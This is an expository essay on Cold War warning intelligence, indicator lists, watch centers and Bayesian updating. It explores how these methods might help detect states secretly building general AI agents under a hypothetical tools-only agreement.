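# Cold War warning intelligence and indicator lists, applied to AI agent programs

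## Warning intelligence and undeclared AI agent programs: the basic terms

Warning intelligence is intelligence work meant to alert decision-makers to a hostile or prohibited action early enough for them to respond. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) traces the start of warning as a separate specialty to the first years of the Cold War, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other alarms led American and British services to start piecing together scattered signs of what the Soviet Union might do next. Much of the vocabulary below follows Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. The specialty's characteristic tool is the indicator list, a written set of steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, which analysts compare with what they observe.

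A similar problem could arise with artificial intelligence. Suppose that states agreed to build only tool AI, which answers questions or carries out bounded tasks, and not agents, which pursue goals by their own actions. The parties would need a way to learn whether one of them was secretly building agents. Inspection is the obvious method. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways of doing it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but noted that the checks need some participation from the countries being monitored. A government that is cheating will participate as little as it can. Cold War warning analysts expected no help from the other side, so both their methods and their failures are worth studying. What would an indicator list for hidden agent programs contain, and would it have the same weaknesses as the Cold War lists?

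### Tools and agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. On this account, agency comes in degrees and depends on how strongly a system is directed at goals, how intelligent it is, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Here, "AI agent" means an AI system toward the high end of that scale, one that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction.

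AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a tool. In a sense it is trying to win, but it can only make moves on a board. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives it as an example of a system that is highly capable yet narrow and very controllable. An agent, by contrast, might be told to furnish an office within a budget. It would search for suppliers, write to them, compare their offers and place the orders, and if a delivery failed it would find another supplier, all without anyone approving the individual steps.

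The same model would be a tool if it were asked only for a list of good suppliers. A tool can therefore be easy to turn into an agent, and people who want to build only tools know this. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn their own non-agentic design into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back what happened, and asking again. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A state with a strong, lawful tool may therefore already have much of what it needs for an agent.

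An undeclared agent program is an organized effort to build general autonomous AI agents that is hidden from those entitled to know of it under a rule or agreement. The definition excludes a lone engineer connecting a model to a web browser, which is not an organized effort, and work on self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general. Most importantly, it excludes research that companies keep secret from competitors when no rule gives anyone a right to know about it.

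### Proposals to stop at tools

Bengio and colleagues propose a research direction rather than a ban. Their "Scientist AI" would have two components: a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Researchers could use it to speed up science. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk is too high, so the plan allows for other people building agents anyway. Bengio and colleagues also briefly express the hope that, if there were a safe way to get most of the benefits of AI, governments might find it easier to coordinate on international rules against the worst risks.

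Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes that their developers face strict liability, which means responsibility for harm without proof of fault, and in some cases personal criminal liability. Systems shown to be weak, narrow or passive would be exempt from the strict standard. He would also require licensing, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. As a backstop, he would cap the total computation used to produce any model's output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the rate at which a model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. When he wrote in March 2025, no system had used as much computation as the first cap allows.

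Aguirre's rules do not prohibit agents. His "Tool AI" is a wider category than tool AI as used above, since it includes an automated auction bidder, which acts on its own but can do little else. The compute caps do not depend on whether a system is an agent either. He expects them to stop a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but doubts that they would prevent powerful general systems below that level unless governments set them quite low. He also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would route all frontier development through a single international body under categorical prohibitions, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own. The agreement in the opening question, which allows only tools and no general agents, is stricter than Aguirre's rules and probably a cleaner test case than any real treaty would be.

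That agreement is hypothetical. The closest thing to a general AI law that Aguirre discusses is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which prohibits some systems, regulates others according to risk, and exempts military AI. He reads the Act as not treating human-level or superhuman general AI as an unacceptable risk, and as doing nothing to prevent anyone from developing it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, though in less detail than he would like, but the government had rescinded it by the time he wrote.

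In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost all the tasks people perform. They argued that commercial and military competition favors more autonomous systems. Aguirre reported that autonomy, including long-range planning, still lagged behind other abilities, but that the companies were putting vast resources into closing the gap and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent." His assessment of the lag dates from early 2025 and is no guide to what agents can do today. The resources committed to agents are more relevant to the risk of cheating, because a state that signed a tools-only agreement would be giving up something its own companies badly wanted to build.

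### The vocabulary of warning

One military example can illustrate most of the terms. Two neighboring states have poor relations. The eastern state keeps a division in barracks forty kilometers from the border, and the division's live ammunition is normally kept under guard in a depot farther back.

The western state's intelligence service has a list, drawn up in quieter times, that includes the line "combat units near the border receive live ammunition." That line is an indicator, which Grabo defines as "a known or theoretical step which the enemy should or may take" in preparing for hostilities. One night an agent reports trucks loading at the depot. The report is an indication, evidence that the indicator is now occurring. Grabo wanted analysts to use "indicator" for what they expect and "indication" for what they see, but admitted that many did not. The ammunition line resembles a real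 entry. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* reproduces part of the list that the US National Indications Center used, which includes the release or delivery of specially controlled weapons and equipment to combat units.

An indication can be weak because the agent may be wrong about the trucks or because the analysts may be wrong about what the trucks mean. Grabo recommended writing "if true, this indicates" when the report is in doubt and "this may indicate" when its meaning is in doubt. Indications can also be evidence against war. If the division has its ammunition but nobody has called up reservists or requisitioned transport, that absence is probably a negative indication, at least of anything imminent. Other indications are indirect. An order cancelling leave for the depot's guards might mean that the depot will soon issue ammunition, which might in turn mean an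 attack or an exercise.

Warning intelligence differs from current intelligence, the daily reporting of what has just happened, in that old reports count as much as new ones. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article on the warning analyst's work, describes the analyst checking incoming scraps of information against a mental indicator list and returning to small items received long before. An analyst will interpret the trucks at the depot differently if he remembers a doubtful six-week-old report that the division had been surveying sites for field hospitals.

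Warning analysis ends in a warning judgment, the conclusion given to decision-makers about whether the feared action is being prepared. Grabo insisted that this judgment is a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late to matter. It is also useless if it stays with the analysts. In *Warning Intelligence*, a short 1987 monograph, Grabo made it an axiom that the decision-maker must know he has been warned and must trust the warning enough to act.

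Strategic and tactical warning differ in timing. Strategic warning comes early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. The western analysts give strategic warning if they conclude from the ammunition and other signs that an attack is probable while the government still has time to reinforce the border or open talks. Tactical warning comes when the action is under way or too close to be called back. For example, radar and forward posts report the division moving toward the border, and only the local commander can do much about it. American military usage blurred the distinction, because the official dictionary that Grabo cited defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent," possibly only minutes ahead. She thought this unrealistic. In her view, a warning is strategic if analysts recognize that an attack is probable, whether or not anyone can say when.

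Even so, the boundary is not sharp. Grabo asked whether a warning on the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet forces entered Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical, and left the question open. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) reviewed decades of writing and consulted practitioners. He found little agreement on what the terms mean and recommended that American intelligence phase out both in favor of definitions of warning as a mission, a communication and a mindset. He may well be right about a large bureaucracy in which different offices use the same word differently. But the terms are still useful for comparing one problem with another, because they separate warnings that leave a government some choice from warnings that leave it almost none.

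Capability is also different from intention. When the ammunition arrives, the eastern division becomes capable of fighting, and with luck observers can see and count that change. Intention is what the eastern leadership has decided to do with the division, which photographs can't show. Ramsey and Boerner write that the analyst tries to determine intent from observed actions and so must rely heavily on inference.

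The inference could be wrong if, for example, the western state put its own troops on alert last week and the division is drawing ammunition out of fear. In the 1987 monograph, Grabo warned that an action which looks offensive may be defensive, and that analysts who do not know what their own government has been doing can misread it. She thought political context decides questions of intention, although political signs are vaguer than military ones and far easier to fake. The one inference she allowed from capability alone was that a leadership behind a sudden, massive buildup beyond any legitimate defensive need probably means to use force, or at least expects to have to. One division drawing ammunition is far too little to support that inference.

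The example does not fit undeclared AI agent programs in every respect, because such a program looks more like arms control cheating than like an invasion. In 1972 Grabo largely confined the term "warning intelligence" to military action by Communist states and other developments in which those states might become involved. By 1987 she counted the verification of arms control agreements, in particular warning of Soviet attempts to deceive, among the newer warning problems, but she thought specialists could best handle it and kept her attention on the threat of attack.

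### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

The remaining terms are used to evaluate warnings. A hit is a warning of something that was being prepared, as when the analysts warn of an attack and the eastern state is getting ready for one. A miss is a failure to warn of something that was being prepared, as when the analysts mistake the trucks for routine resupply and the division then crosses the border. A false alarm is a warning of something that was not being prepared, as when the analysts warn of an attack but the ammunition was for target practice. The base rate is how often the feared thing occurs among all the cases or periods watched. If the division draws live ammunition twenty times in ten years and one of those occasions precedes an attack, the base rate is one in twenty.

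Scoring real warnings is harder than these definitions suggest. Grabo recalled that Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Warnings of each planned date looked false when the date passed, but they had been valid when issued, so they were not false alarms under the definition above. The French and Dutch nevertheless grew skeptical, and both failed to alert their forces for the attack that came on 10 May 1940. A warning can also look false because it worked. If the western state reinforces its border and the eastern leadership therefore calls off the attack, an outsider could easily record the warning as a false alarm.

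Base rates are hard to estimate because the feared events are rare. In 1972, Grabo counted only a dozen or so crises in the previous twenty years that merited study as warning problems, spread around the edge of the Communist world and Cuba. An analyst might live through one or two in a career. People can at least study and argue over those crises. No comparable record exists for undeclared agent programs, and none can exist until there is a rule for such a program to break.

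## What an indicator list is and how it is compiled

American and British intelligence agencies began writing indicator lists around 1948. Sayle (2025), in *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, links the first lists to the Communist coup in Prague that February, after which analysts in both countries looked for signs that the Red Army would seize Berlin. The British wrote a "check list" for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and shared it with the Americans, who seem to have produced a much longer list of 112 indicators. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London cut that to 81 and approved its own paper, "Indications of Russian Preparedness for War." Ocker's *Indications of Russian Preparedness for War*, a memorandum on a paper of that name, is dated 24 September 1948, so the exchange probably took about half a year. A British annex with a similar title, *Indications of Russian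 Preparations for War*, begins with large-scale training in combined operations, the building of landing craft, and secret arrangements to refuel submarines at remote points.

Sayle reports that some US State Department officials wanted indicator lists to make watching more systematic, but worried from the start that choosing and approving official indicators "might lead to a mechanical handling of the watching process."

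The earliest lists treated the Communist world as a single enemy. According to Grabo, they made little distinction between what the Soviet Union might do and what China or North Korea might do. During the 1950s, analysts and military commands wrote many special lists for places such as Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia, mostly for their own use. From the end of that decade, the agencies tried to replace these with single lists they all agreed on, and they wrote separate ones for the Soviet Union and China.

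### Where the items come from

According to Grabo, the premise of the method is that a nation preparing for war will or may take certain measures, and that it helps to identify them beforehand as specifically as possible. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a classified 1959 article by an experienced practitioner, defines an indicator more strictly, as a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities.

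The choice between "may" and "must" affects what an analyst can infer when nothing happens. If the eastern division in the earlier example cannot fight without its live ammunition, an observer who sees the ammunition still in the depot can rule out an attack by that division tonight. But if the division might or might not cancel leave before attacking, seeing its soldiers go home for the weekend is much weaker evidence against an attack.

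Neither word establishes what a step means when it does occur, since the division also draws ammunition for target practice. Patton therefore also asked whether each step would only, or most likely, follow a decision to fight. The two tests can give different results. Issuing ammunition is necessary for an attack but also fairly routine. Moving the government out of the capital may not be necessary, but few governments would do it for practice.

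Grabo names three sources of items, one of which is logic and long historical precedent. Any army that means to attack has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give the order. Items from this source apply to every army but are too general to help much.

Indicator lists become more specific when analysts know the enemy's doctrine. Once analysts knew how the Soviet army planned to use airborne troops, or how the authorities meant to protect civilians in a nuclear war, they could say what to look for. Grabo attributes most of the lists' improvement over twenty years to this kind of knowledge.

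The third source is what the enemy did in a recent crisis. Grabo valued it highly but thought some crises were more informative than others. If a crisis ends without fighting, nobody can be sure which of the observed actions were preparations for war. Old cases also become less useful as armies change. She thought the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 was an uncertain guide to what China would do two decades later. She also considered the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956 much less useful than the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, after which analysts revised the lists.

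Her example of an item that needs breaking down is "mobilization of manpower," which might become a dozen or more entries. The U.S. Air Force's declassified *Indications List*, which has 373 numbered entries, shows how compilers did this. Eight consecutive entries deal mainly with manpower. The Soviet Union might call up men it had recently released, keep conscripts past their discharge date, register civilians for service, or replace young men in static guard units with older ones. It might also recall reservists and take workers of military age out of industry, call up everyone with experience at sea, put armed guards on merchant ships, and fill its units to full strength. A foreign visitor is in no position to report "mobilization," but he may well notice that an older man has replaced the sentry on a railway bridge.

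Other entries are more peculiar, such as "Removal of street signs and other guides to locations" and "Movement of large quantities of burn ointment." Many depend on words like "unusual" and "increased." To apply such an entry, users must know how much shipping, censorship or night flying is usual, so their knowledge of peacetime routine limits how useful the list is.

Political items are the weakest. Grabo writes that they are fewer and more vaguely worded than other items, and she quotes "Protracted high-level leadership meetings" and "A general hardening of foreign policy." The meetings might be about war or about unrest at home. Analysts can measure changes in an army against tables that fix the men and equipment of each unit, but they have no such table for a political leadership.

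### Why lists grew long and lost their timetable

A great power can take many actions before a war, and each may have several signs visible from outside, so an indicator list can grow very long. Patton planned a general list of major actions and detailed lists by function, with separate ones for bombers, ground forces, diplomacy, civil defense, military medicine and the weather service. He also wanted lists for particular kinds of observer. American embassy staff in Moscow could look for closed subway stations and for fire engines missing from their usual places, and legal travelers could have a list of things visible from a train window. Further lists would name the installations and units whose activity mattered most. He expected the result to be "a massive document" and planned a one-sheet version of each list.

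Lists also grew because compilers merged them. According to its cover memorandum, the Air Force list came from an analysis of existing lists "collected from many sources," and the merging left overlapping entries. Bringing units up to full strength appears five times: once for all the services, once each for the air, ground and naval forces, and once for long-range bombers. A single Soviet order could trigger all five. The National Indications Center list that Ramsey and Boerner describe was shorter, with 123 indicators.

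Early compilers often sorted items by time as well as by subject. Patton used four stages: long range, medium range, short range, and immediate. He wanted to separate slow preparations, which might not commit the enemy to anything, from urgent and costly ones, which probably did. The stages would also give analysts some sense of how close an attack might be.

Grabo reported that most lists had dropped these divisions by 1972. She agreed that some preparations take longer than others, but she doubted that assigning them to stages in advance was useful and thought it could be dangerous. A new road near a border may be a precaution for some future decade or preparation for an attack next month. Steps that normally come last can come early. A defector said that his Soviet regiment received its ammunition in May 1968, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and then had to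 give it back. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviets compressed all their preparations into a few days. Reports also arrive late, so an action that looks new may have been going on for weeks. Compilers removed some very slow preparations altogether, which is sensible for detecting an attack but doubtful for an AI program that might take years.

Grabo's examples are convincing evidence against using the stages as a timetable. They are less convincing against Patton's other purpose, because a step that takes many resources and is hard to explain except by war is still stronger evidence than an ambiguous one that takes few, even if nobody can say how many days before the attack it will come.

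Lists went out of date, however they were arranged. Patton admitted that this often happened quickly and that he had no satisfactory list for missiles, though he hoped that experience with American missiles would help. Two years later, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961), American intelligence expected dependable military indicators to become fewer and harder to observe as missiles gained in importance and Soviet forces kept themselves at higher readiness. It thought that the Soviets would still make physical preparations, because they would have to prepare for retaliation, but that analysts would have to rely more on ambiguous signs not directly related to those preparations. Grabo found it hardest to write precise items for such signs.

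### What a list is good for

Grabo warned that every crisis produces some developments that nobody had thought to put on the list. Most of the items on a list will not happen even in a real crisis. She wrote that a major mobilization may involve only a fairly small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and that even the best collection system would probably detect a still smaller fraction. Some of the most important actions come just before the attack, when collectors are least likely to detect them in time. She still wanted compilers to include items that seemed undetectable, because someone might happen to detect them.

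Suppose an indicator list has 120 items, an enemy is doing the 30 that its plan requires, and collectors detect 8 of those. Of the 112 items left blank, 90 are not happening and 22 are happening undetected, but the analyst cannot tell which are which. If he reasons that only 7 percent of the list has come true, he will feel fairly safe, although the enemy may have finished preparing.

Grabo advised that when trouble seems to be developing, an analyst should sort the blanks on the list into steps that have certainly not occurred and steps he has too little information to judge. The second group shows where to send collectors. For example, if nobody knows whether the army has requisitioned trucks from civilian owners, somebody in the field may be able to find out. If it is impossible to find out in that area, that is also worth knowing.

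She also saw lists as a way to educate analysts. She thought the most valuable thing about them might be the work of writing them, because it made analysts go through an enemy's likely steps in detail. It also brought together specialists who knew how an army's supply system worked and warning analysts who knew what sort of thing to look for but often didn't know the specifics. She thought the time would probably not have been wasted even if everyone had then put the finished list away and forgotten it.

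Something close to this happened to many copies. Every military attaché abroad was supposed to carry a list, but Grabo wrote that in practice it was one more document to keep in the safe. An attaché who read it would find most of the items beyond his reach and the rest too general. He would also have a better sense of what was abnormal in his own area than any list could give him, and whatever he noticed would need more explanation than a category allowed. In a crisis, he needed headquarters to tell him that something might be wrong, and exactly what to look for and where. Grabo saw more promise in short lists written for a particular city or area, which resemble Patton's lists for embassy staff and train passengers, though she noted that they still needed much work.

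### Why counting does not produce warning

Grabo rejects the most tempting way to use a list: the "mere ticking off of items," she writes, "has never produced warning--and it never will." Yet people kept trying to build devices for it. The entries in the Air Force list were meant partly as controls for mechanical and graphic aids then under construction, and Air Defense Command's *Manual for the Operation of the ADC Indications Board* describes one such device in detail.

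The board was a modified piece of commercial equipment for tracking factory orders. It had a row for each of 100 indications and columns for the days of the past six months. When a report came in, a duty officer judged how far it showed the conditions for an attack had been met and put a colored peg in the row. Dark red meant all the conditions for that indication had probably been met. Once a week a committee reviewed the pegs and gave each row an overall color. A blue peg marked a row where collection was failing, which was a sensible way to distinguish missing information from a lack of activity to report.

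Sayle recounts G. G. Crean's objections, which are still good ones. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, saw the command's board in March 1954. He reported that a peg could represent a physical fact such as a new airfield but hardly a political situation. He also thought that indications might pile up without anyone re-evaluating the old ones, until the whole board showed that war should break out and no war did. The manual's weekly committee partly addresses the second objection, at least on paper, but not Crean's underlying point that the board could not reflect Soviet intentions. The officer in charge also conceded that the board gave no particular weight to any individual indication. Since five entries cover filling up units, the lack of weighting could seriously distort the overall picture.

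Ramsey and Boerner tried giving the items weights. They took 28 indicators and seven explanations for Soviet behavior, including surprise attack, limited war, and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five people familiar with warning work rated how far each indicator supported or counted against each explanation, on a scale from +2 to −2, making 196 judgments each.

This reasoning is better than counting indicators. An indicator helps an analyst choose between two scenarios only if its weights for them differ. If stricter censorship earns +1.5 under both limited war and diplomatic crisis, an analyst who observes it learns something, but not which of the two is more likely.

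The judges agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. Some disagreements came from vague definitions of the explanations, and new definitions removed much of the discrepancy. Others were too deep to reconcile. Ramsey and Boerner then averaged the weights for eight indicators. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from a smaller war each had a distinctive pattern, while limited war and guerrilla war looked nearly the same. The experiment usefully made analysts' assumptions explicit. But the weights were opinions that nobody had checked against what states had actually done before wars and before false alarms, and there were too few cases to do so properly.

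Even good weights would not help an analyst who was sure that no attack was coming. In her second volume, Grabo quotes a colleague who argued that people see an activity as preparation for an attack only if they already think the enemy might attack. Warning analysts try to reconstruct a plan from fragments and infer a decision from the plan, but they cannot start without some idea of what the decision might be. Someone who finds an attack inconceivable will assume that the trucks at the ammunition depot are part of an exercise, and if more trucks arrive, will assume that the exercise is a large one.

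To guard against complacency, Patton wanted warning analysts to adopt the working hypothesis that the Soviets were looking for an opportune time to start a war, and always to consider an exercise as a possible deployment or rehearsal. Almost anything an army does can be made to fit that hypothesis, so Patton relied on joint discussion between agencies to control the risk of false alarms. He also looked for patterns of activity consistent with some stage of preparation, so that analysts could use the first few indications to work out what else to look for. If the next expected steps then appeared, the case for warning became stronger. This is a much better use of a list than counting indications, because the analyst makes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

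### The indications chronology

Grabo preferred a simpler tool than any of these, the indications chronology, and thought that no method yet devised was as useful when it was properly prepared. It is a chronological list of brief entries recording every known development, alleged plan or rumor that might point to aggressive action or is otherwise abnormal. The analyst marks doubtful reports as doubtful and preferably notes the source. He has to show only that the entries might be connected, not that they are. He also enters significant actions by his own side, because the enemy may be reacting to them.

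The essential rule is to enter each event under the date when it occurred, whatever the date of the report. An invented case shows why. The western state's analysts receive five reports about their eastern neighbor over five weeks. A newspaper mentions that the defense minister has cut short a foreign trip. Later come reports about a hospital, a reservist, some freight cars and a depot. The reports concern different subjects, so they probably go to different desks, and at a rate of one a week they alarm nobody. Arranged by date of occurrence, they look like this:

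| Occurred | Report received | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | 10 May | The western state begins an unannounced air exercise |
| 12 May | 14 May | The eastern defense minister cuts short a foreign trip |
| 13 May | 17 June | The ammunition depot cancels leave for its guards |
| 13 May | 2 June | The army recalls a reservist truck driver (secondhand, unconfirmed) |
| 14 May | 23 May | A hospital near the border stops routine operations |
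| 14 May | 9 June | The railways take freight cars off grain transport |

The activity had looked like a trickle but now looks like a burst over three days. Somebody in the eastern capital probably made a decision on about 12 May. Grabo says that chronologies can reveal when a decision was made and that several military preparations began together. However, the eastern leadership may have mistaken the air exercise in the first line for the start of an attack and ordered precautions. Putting the events in order shows the analysts that they are linked and which three days to investigate, but not what the eastern leaders intended.

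The link would have been harder to see on Air Defense Command's board, because its duty officers seem to have placed pegs as reports arrived, which would have put these five up to five weeks apart. Under a scheme that the Canadians drew up in December 1953, as Sayle describes it, research officers would receive a master list and fill in an index card whenever they met an item on a listed subject. They would have made no card about the hospital if the list had nothing about hospitals. Grabo advised analysts not to use the specific items of an indicator list as file headings, because many headings would stay empty and many reports would fit none of them. A chronology can include any anomaly, even one that the analyst does not yet understand.

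Patton's office had come to similar conclusions about dates. It filed each item on cards three ways, by subject, date and apparent direction of attack. It also kept long paper rolls on which analysts entered events by date of activity, area and subject. But it had to abandon some of its methods because they took too much time and too many people. Grabo gives much the same reason for the scarcity of good chronologies, which require steady, conscientious work when nothing seems to be happening. In a sudden crisis, analysts can barely keep up with incoming reports, and she told them to drop the chronology if it kept them from reading new material.

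So the work has to be done earlier, and somebody has to keep the results. Grabo advised warning offices not to throw out their files on past crises just because they were old. For ten years hardly anyone asked for the studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the Hungarian revolt, but in the summer of 1968 analysts suddenly wanted them.

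## Watch centers and the step from indications to a judgment

Warning work needs someone to keep the chronologies and old files, and before the Korean War the United States had hardly anyone doing it. Grabo repeats a story, without vouching for it, that President Truman read the conflicting reports at the start of the Berlin blockade in 1948 and asked who was keeping track of "all these indications." By early 1949 at least two groups were trying to, one inside Army intelligence and the other meeting under the CIA with members from several agencies. Their informal reports probably never reached a policymaker.

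### The Watch Committee and its successors

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Within weeks the Army was chairing a weekly meeting on indications with the Air Force and the Navy. The State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI soon joined. In January 1951 this group became the Watch Committee, which issued a numbered report every week. In 1954 it gained a full-time interagency staff, called the National Indications Center, and a senior CIA official became its permanent chairman.

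In quiet weeks the report might contain little and end with a negative judgment. The standard wording was that the Soviet Union would not start hostilities in the near future, and "near future" could mean anything from a week to several months. Grabo defended these reports as a kind of insurance, since they showed that somebody had looked, but she also saw how misleading they could be. She estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 percent of the time, so an office that received no current information could issue the same reassurance and nearly always be right. Most readers would probably assume that the office had considerable evidence.

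Watch officers in the round-the-clock alert centers read incoming reports, told the right analysts and officials about anything abnormal, and kept in touch with other centers. By 1987, according to Grabo's monograph, every major intelligence agency had such a center, and the Defense Department ran a worldwide network of them. People often called them indications centers, but Grabo thought this was a mistake because most did little analysis. A watch officer might never have seen the report from two months earlier that would explain a new one.

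The National Indications Center was supposed to do that slower work, but it was in a weak position. It could send questions to collectors in the field only through another agency. It had no printing shop, and nobody at the top of the system argued for its views. Other agencies reviewed its papers before release, and the reviewers had often already published an opinion on the subject. Grabo worked there and was plainly frustrated, so her account may overstate the problems. But she describes a real flaw in the design, which was that the center needed the agreement of the people whose judgments it was meant to check. Able analysts tended to leave, partly because they had little to do for long periods.

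The Watch Committee ended in 1975, though Grabo does not say why. Its research staff shrank, and a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who answered to the Director of Central Intelligence, eventually took charge of the warning effort. Citing an article by John Gentry, Kimmelman's master's thesis, *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (2017), reports that the Director of National Intelligence abolished that post in 2011. The thesis adds that in 2017 nobody in American intelligence had the job of combining material from every agency into a forward-looking estimate.

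The main substitute for a central office is the doctrine that every analyst is a warning officer. Davis (2003), in a paper on strategic warning for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, describes this as the official position. "Probably so," he comments, "if intent rather than effect is the standard." He thought that the staff cuts of the 1990s had reduced strategic warning much more sharply than tactical warning, and that the first response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was to move still more analysts to tactical work. The doctrine is attractive because specialists know their countries best, but analysts who must fit warning around daily reporting will probably put the reporting first, especially in a crisis.

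In 2024 Proctor still considered warning doctrine and the value of separate warning offices open to debate. He divides warning into four functions: looking for new threats, following known ones, informing decisions during a crisis, and telling the people who can act. He holds that an intelligence service has to perform all four, however it arranges its offices.

### One report, from collection to delivery

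Grabo describes five stages of warning, which overlap in practice. Collectors obtain raw reports. Someone selects the ones that may bear on the enemy's plans. Analysts evaluate what those reports establish as fact, then assess what the facts mean for the enemy's likely course of action. Finally, they deliver the judgment to a decision-maker.

Suppose the border between the eastern and western states in the earlier example runs along a river. A western salesman traveling in the eastern state sees a train loaded with pontoons, the floating sections of a military bridge, and tells his embassy.

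A witness may report too little detail for analysts to judge what is happening. In late July 1968, American and other tourists saw Soviet forces moving into Poland and told the US embassy, but their reports were so vague that analysts could not tell how much of the movement was combat troops and how much was supplies. In other cases, there may be no witness report at all. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent at least 20,000 combat troops to Cuba, thousands of them through the port of Kaliningrad, less than 25 miles from Poland. Grabo writes that not even a rumor of the movement through the port reached the West.

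The embassy also has to say who the source is. If the salesman tells his story to two embassies and each sends it home under a code number, headquarters may think it has confirmation. Some sources invent reports for money. In the summer of 1950, analysts probably spent well over half their time on false reports about Chinese Communist plans.

A duty officer at headquarters decides whether the report of the pontoons belongs in the warning file. On a quiet day it probably goes in. In a crisis, an analyst may have ten times as many items he should deal with, and he may remember a relevant report from weeks ago but not have time to find it. Some important reports about Soviet intentions toward Czechoslovakia in 1968 apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, partly because there was so much else to send them.

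The way an agency divides its work can have the same effect. For most of 1962, one group of American analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. Soviet leaders oddly seemed to expect a settlement over Berlin that year, but hardly anyone connected this with Cuba until the missiles were there. In the invented case, a report about the pontoons might go to a railway specialist while a report of soldiers measuring the river's current goes to somebody else.

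Next, analysts try to establish whether there was a train, whose pontoons it carried, and whether other reports place a bridging regiment on the move. They may be unable to find an answer even when it exists. When the Cuban missile crisis broke, early reports put some Soviet units at "combat readiness number one." Warning officials could not find out whether that was the highest or lowest level of readiness. Soviet documents in American hands contained the answer, but nobody found it until the crisis was over.

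Suppose everyone now accepts that a bridging regiment has moved up to the river. It may be there for an exercise, as a precaution, or to carry an army across. Many people help decide which, and Grabo thought that adding more usually diluted the judgment for the sake of agreement. In her experience, a minority was often closest to the truth. Its members were scattered through all the agencies, so they could not use the customary footnote, which recorded the dissent of a whole agency.

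That observation needs caution, because any large organization contains several minority views before a crisis, and people remember the one that turned out to be right. To show that minority views deserve more weight, she would have had to count the times when a few analysts expected an attack and none came. She is more convincing when she advises that senior officials should ask whether there is a view they have not heard.

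The last stage is delivering the judgment to its readers. The report on the pontoons might say that the eastern state can cross the river if it decides to. Grabo warned that a busy reader may find such a sentence reassuring because it suggests that no decision has been made, when the analysts believe one probably has. Reviewers and editors may have added so many qualifications that the original meaning is lost. After a disaster, an agency can search its old publications for ominous phrases and present them as warnings, even though they were buried in long factual texts at the time.

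### Facts that analysts were not allowed to know

Warning analysts were supposed to allow for their own side's actions, but the American system often hid those actions from them. Indications analysts learned at once that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, even though the government was guarding the discovery extremely closely. Yet they could not get information about the movement of American units to Florida, which thousands of servicemen and their families knew about. Months later, researchers trying to work out when the Soviets might have realized that the Americans had found the missiles asked for the dates of the US alerts and deployments, and officials refused. Before North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, most analysts did not know it was off North Korea, so they had no particular reason to tell anyone about a small oddity in North Korean naval activity.

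According to Grabo, neither side usually sees the gap. The senior official assumes that someone between him and the desk analyst is putting all the information together, and the analyst, particularly an inexperienced one, assumes the same. Grabo did not think that everyone should know everything, and secrecy does protect sources that a service may never replace. She wanted senior officials to decide beforehand to relax the secrecy rules quickly when an emergency approached. But somebody must first suspect an emergency, and the withheld facts may be the ones that would have raised the suspicion.

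### Odds instead of impressions

The step from facts to meaning depends heavily on impressions, and people have tried to replace them with calculation. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which tells a person how much to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is being prepared, divided by the probability of seeing it if no attack is being prepared. Suppose the western analysts start with odds of 1 to 19 (a probability of 5 percent) that the eastern state is preparing an attack. They then learn that the pontoons have moved, which they judge four times as likely if an attack is being prepared. They also learn that the hospital near the border has stopped routine operations, which they judge three times as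 likely. If the two indications are independent, the odds become 1 × 4 × 3 to 19, or 12 to 19, and the probability is 12/31, about 39 percent.

Counting cases in 2,000 similar hypothetical months, 100 of them with an attack in preparation, gives the same result. The pontoons move in 80 percent of those 100 months and 20 percent of the other 1,900. The hospital stops operations in 60 percent and 20 percent, respectively. Both happen in 48 of the months with an attack in preparation and 76 of the months without one. An analyst who sees both is therefore in one of 124 months, and an attack is in preparation in 48 of them.

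Two fairly strong indications have made war much more likely, but still less likely than not. Many people would find this surprising because they focus on the indications and forget how rarely an adversary is preparing an attack. If the starting odds were 1 to 99, the same evidence would raise the probability to only about 11 percent.

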